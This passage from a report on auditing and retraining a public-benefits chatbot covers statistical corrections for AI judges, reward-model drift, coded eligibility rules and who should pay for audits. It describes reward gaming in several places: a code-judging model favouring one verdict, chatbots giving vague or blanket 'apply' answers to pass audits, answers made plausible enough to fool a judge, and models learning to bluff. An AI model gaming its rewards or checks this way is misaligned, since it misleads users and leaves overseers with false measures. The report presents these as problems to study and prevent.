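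According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the corrected estimate stays valid no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as they don't depend on the checked data. A developer who trains the judge on all 400 checked answers can't also use them to correct the estimate, because the judge would look more accurate on those answers than it is on the rest. The developer could instead train the judge on 200 and keep the other 200 for the correction.

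### From an average to individual answers

A developer who knows that 10% of the noes are wrong still doesn't know which ones. Suppose 18 of the judge's 24 flags are right. Then the judge flags about 6,000 of the 100,000 answers, of which about 4,500 are wrong, and misses another 5,500 wrong answers among the 94,000 it passes. Adding four points to the average doesn't identify any of those 5,500. Reinforcement learning rewards answers one at a time, so a corrected average can help the developer choose between two chatbots and still leave the training unchanged.

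The developer can correct the training by turning each checked answer into a comparison in the preference data. For each of the 40 wrong noes, an expert writes the answer the chatbot should have given, and the developer marks it as the winner over the chatbot's answer. The developer should also add the 360 correct noes, each marked as the winner over a wrong yes. Otherwise, "no" would lose in all of these comparisons, and the reward model might learn that noes are bad in general.

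The developer can then weight each comparison by the harm the wrong answer would do. Suppose 100 people ask questions that the reward model can't tell apart, and 10 of them are entitled to the benefit. If every comparison counts equally, "no" wins 90 times and "apply" wins 10 times, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores "no" higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If a missed benefit costs $3,000 and a wasted claim $50, each win for "apply" should count 60 times as much as a win for "no". The same expert checks then score "apply" higher by ln(600/90), or about 1.9, which trains the chatbot to say "apply" instead of "no".

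A few hundred such comparisons are easily lost among tens of thousands of ordinary ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that simply mixing a few human judgements into a large set of AI judgements doesn't generally remove the AI's bias. Their solution applies the same correction as before to the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, which measures how badly the model fits the preferences:

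$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI, all}} - \left(L_{\text{AI, checked}} - L_{\text{human, checked}}\right)$$

The model still learns from all the AI's judgements. But wherever a human has checked a comparison, the term in brackets measures any error the AI's verdict caused in the loss and subtracts it.

Xia and colleagues tested this by taking preference data with known labels, reversing 40% of them at random, and restoring the true label for a random fifth of the data. On a task of writing positive film reviews, a model trained on the mixed labels without the correction beat the starting model 84% of the time. With the correction it won 93% of the time, close to the 96% achieved by training only on true labels. In a more realistic dialogue test, a small AI model supplied the biased judgements and a much larger one stood in for the humans. The correction raised the win rate from 74% to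 80%, compared with 84% for training on the larger model's judgements alone. *DeDPO* (2026) reports similar gains for models that generate images.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than a benefits chatbot would be. Labels reversed at random are still right on average, while a judge that applies a $3,000 savings limit is wrong about Ohio every time. Restoring one label in five also takes far more checking than one in 250. With so few checks, the correction becomes noisy, and any mistake by an expert counts 250 times.

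A more basic limit is that the audit can miss rare errors. If a little-known rule leads to 50 wrong "no" answers among the 100,000, there is an 82% chance that none of them is among the 400 checked. In that case, the audit can still estimate the overall error rate correctly, but the reward model will learn nothing about that rule.

For common errors, people can read the 40 answers and look for a cause, which the formulas can't do. Suppose 15 of the answers apply the federal savings limit in states that have dropped it. That suggests about 3,750 such errors among the 100,000 conversations. A program can search those conversations for noes that mention savings, and the experts can check the results. This gives the developer far more examples of the error than another random draw would. The extra cases should go into the training data but not into the estimate of the error rate, because they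 weren't chosen at random.

### Why one audit isn't enough

After retraining, the chatbot gives different answers, and the old checks may no longer describe them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model normally learns only from answers the chatbot wrote before reinforcement learning began. As the chatbot changes, the reward model becomes less accurate, and its scores keep rising while people see no improvement in the answers, or even a decline.

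Ackermann and colleagues fix part of this without any new human judgements, by retraining the reward model with different weights on the old comparisons. If the new chatbot is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the two answers in a comparison, that comparison counts four times as much. In their tests on summaries and chatbot replies, this gave better models than standard RLHF. But the method can only reweight existing comparisons. If none of them involved Ohio's savings limit, the reward model can't learn about it this way.

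An AI judge can go out of date in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's marks using two rates measured on checked answers: how often the judge recognises correct answers and how often it recognises wrong ones. These rates can change with each new version of the chatbot, so rates measured once may not be accurate for later versions.

In the example, the judge catches 18 of 40 wrong answers, or 45%, and wrongly flags 6 of 360 correct ones, or about 1.7%. Suppose 10% of the retrained chatbot's "no" answers are still wrong, but it explains them so plausibly that the judge now catches only 10% of the errors. If the judge wrongly flags correct answers at the same rate as before, it flags 2.5% of all the "no" answers. Using the old rates, the developer would calculate an error rate of (2.5 − 1.7)/(45 − 1.7), or about 2%, and conclude that training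 had removed four-fifths of the errors, even though the actual error rate was still 10%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One AI judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a margin of error that firmly excluded a tie. Only a tuned correction with separate checks for each model put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at about 15 points.

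The developer therefore needs a new random audit after each major retraining, and 400 answers may be too few. An audit of that size could detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, but could not reliably detect a fall from 10% to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall, the developer would need to check about 1,350 answers from each version.

The developer should also compare the number of people wrongly turned away, not just the error rate. If the old chatbot said no to 100,000 people, 10,000 of them wrongly, and the new one says no to 50,000, 6,000 of them wrongly, the error rate has risen from 10% to 12% but 4,000 fewer people have been turned away by mistake.

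### Training against the rules themselves

A developer could avoid much of this by checking answers against the rules while the chatbot is still in training. Engineers write the eligibility rules as a program, invent thousands of households, and reward the chatbot when its answer matches the program's. They don't have to wait for an agency's decision, and the chatbot loses as much reward for a wrong no as for a wrong yes, because the program computes the right answer for every household.

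*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends making a task checkable by a program whenever possible. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and needs almost no resources to run, while a reward model is only an approximation whose flaws the chatbot can learn to exploit. But programs usually can't check whether an open-ended answer is helpful, so they can't replace human judgement entirely.

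Experts can also write the test cases by hand. In Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a person who has lost their job and has $10,000 in the bank asks whether they can get food stamps. The right answer is no if they live in Texas and yes if they live in California, and the chatbot may also refuse to answer. When Propel ran the test, all the Anthropic and Google models got the California question right, while OpenAI's models got it wrong or refused. Those models are now old, but pairs like this are still a good design because a chatbot that always gives the same answer, yes or no, gets only one question in each pair right.

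Without such pairs, a chatbot can earn rewards by guessing the more common answer. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) shows this with a model trained to judge computer programs, 85% of which were faulty. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model could favour "faulty" without testing anything. Its rewards rose during training, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The remedy was to give little reward for a correct "faulty" unless the model also produced a working example of the fault. Similarly, a benefits chatbot could earn the full reward for answering no only if it named the rule and the fact that made the person ineligible. The answer to the mother in Ohio would not earn the full reward, because Ohio has no such rule.

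*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when rewards of this kind teach a model to bluff, also uses matched pairs. Each pair has a puzzle whose conclusion follows from the given facts and a version with one element changed so that the conclusion no longer follows. The two versions have the same length and form, so the model can't tell them apart by appearance.

Coded rules work best where the law is public and the facts determine the answer, as with savings limits, income limits and appeal deadlines. For the error in this report's main example, they provide a better training signal than ratings, complaints or a small audit. A developer who coded all fifty states' savings limits could test the chatbot on every one in an afternoon.

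Programs that apply the rules work less well for questions about local practice. The rules may give an office 30 days to decide a claim, but they don't show that the office is running two weeks late or that nobody answers its phone. When the rules change, engineers must update the program on the right day, and the chatbot will keep giving the old answers until they retrain it or it looks up the new ones. If the program contains a mistake, the chatbot learns the same mistake in every case.

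Users also leave out facts, such as the state they live in. One solution is to simulate users who reveal their circumstances only when asked. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tests models this way on eligibility for public benefits and other opportunities. The model gets the eligibility requirements, questions a user in as few turns as possible, and then predicts whether the person qualifies. Training on such conversations would reward the clarifying questions that thumbs-up ratings discourage.

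Invented users are still easier to deal with than real ones, because they know whether they have registered for something or whether a grandmother counts as part of the household. A real person may misunderstand the question or not know the answer. Even a narrow test takes a lot of work. The benchmark behind Gosciak and colleagues' caseworker experiment has 770 questions but covers only California, and the right answer depends on particular combinations of the client's circumstances in only 25 of them.

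Coded rules can supply most of the training because they produce unlimited cases with known answers. A random audit draws on questions people really asked, including ones nobody thought to put into the program, so it can show where the rules are incomplete or out of date.

### Safe answers that don't help

Once a developer penalises wrong noes, the chatbot may learn to say "You may be eligible, so check with your local office." No auditor can mark this as false. If this answer replaced all 100,000 noes in the example, the measured error rate would fall from 10% to zero. But the 90,000 people who had been correctly told no would no longer get that answer, and the 10,000 who were entitled would learn only that they might be.

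That has some value, since some of the 10,000 would call the office. Propel counts "contact your eligibility worker" as a safe answer when a chatbot can't do better. It also recognises that some answers are "not incorrect, but vague". Whether "it depends" is a good answer varies with what the user has said. If someone on SNAP asks when to report income from a new job, Propel accepts "it depends" as correct. But if they add that they live in California and that their income reporting threshold is listed as "N/A", the right answer is that they can wait until their next report or renewal.

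Auditors could decide, before they see the chatbot's reply, how specific an answer the user's message allows. They would then mark a vague reply as a failure if the message contained enough facts for a definite answer, and a flat no as a failure if it didn't. The developer also has to choose how heavily to penalize each kind of failure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a vague one earns nothing and a wrong one loses 4. A definite answer then scores better on average only when the chatbot is more than 80% sure. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the chatbot will give a definite answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

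A chatbot could also pass the audit by telling everyone to apply, because an audit that checks only "no" answers would then have nothing to check. Users as a group would even be better off than with the original chatbot, since a wasted claim does much less harm than a missed benefit.

The benefits office would see it differently. If all 100,000 people applied and each of the 90,000 failed claims took a caseworker an hour, those claims would occupy about 50 caseworkers for a year. So the developer should also audit a sample of the yes answers and include the agency's costs in the penalty.

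### When the judge makes the same mistake

An AI judge may have learned the savings limit from the same web pages as the chatbot, and so share its mistake. Judges also tend to be overconfident about answers from models in their own family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) reduces this bias by adjusting the judge's confidence separately for many groups of answers. But the adjusted confidence is meant to predict which answer people would prefer, and people who don't know Ohio's rules may prefer the wrong one.

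A random audit protects the estimated error rate against such shared mistakes. If the judge misses every error about savings limits, the experts still find some of them in the 400 conversations they check, and the correction adds them to the total. The audit protects the training less well, because the judge still approves those wrong answers in the other 99,600 conversations. Using a judge from another company may help, though both companies' models could easily have been trained on the same outdated page.

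The calculation can't correct a mistake that the experts share. The experts must know more than the people who usually give advice, since experienced caseworkers got only about half of the difficult SNAP questions right without help. If the experts mistakenly mark even 4 of the 360 correct "no" answers as wrong, the estimate rises by 1,000 people, so a second expert should confirm at least every answer that the first marks as wrong.

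### Who should pay, and should users be told?

If two experts each spend an hour on every answer at $60 an hour, an audit of 400 answers costs $48,000. That is about $5 for each of the 10,000 people who were wrongly told no, any of whom could be missing thousands of dollars. It is also a small sum for a company that trains large models.

But the developer has little to gain from paying for an audit, since undiscovered errors cost it nothing and an audit would mostly turn up bad news it could have avoided hearing. Propel points out that subjects such as mathematics and programming naturally attract people who write tests for AI models, while a niche like SNAP doesn't. It publishes some of its own test questions so every developer can use them.

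Shared questions spread the cost, and a government or charity could reasonably pay for them, along with an official coded version of the rules. But once a question is public, a model may learn its answer without getting better at similar questions. A random audit of recent conversations avoids this problem, but only the developer has the conversations. A regulator could require the audit and let outsiders choose the sample, as the US Labor Department requires states to check their own refusals. The developer would pay for the audit and couldn't quietly skip it in a bad year.

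The audit also shows the developer which people, about 40 of them, were probably told something false. There is a strong case for telling them. If the mother in Ohio is one of them, she may be losing up to $562 a month, and a short message could end the loss. The message should say that the earlier answer may have been wrong and explain how to apply, but it shouldn't promise an award, because her circumstances may have changed.

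Notifying users of errors has practical problems. Some users are anonymous, and a message about benefits could reach a partner who shares the account and controls the money. Asking users in advance whether and how they want to hear about corrections would solve most of these problems. Companies may also fear that admitting errors will invite lawsuits, and punishing them for errors their audits find would discourage auditing. The law could instead protect developers that audit and promptly inform people, while keeping full liability for those that knew about errors and said nothing.

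Telling only the 40 would leave about 9,960 people with a wrong answer. Where the experts have found a common cause, the developer can instead contact everyone whose conversation fits the pattern. In the savings example, that might be several thousand people, some of whom really don't qualify, so the message should give their state's limit and ask them to check again.
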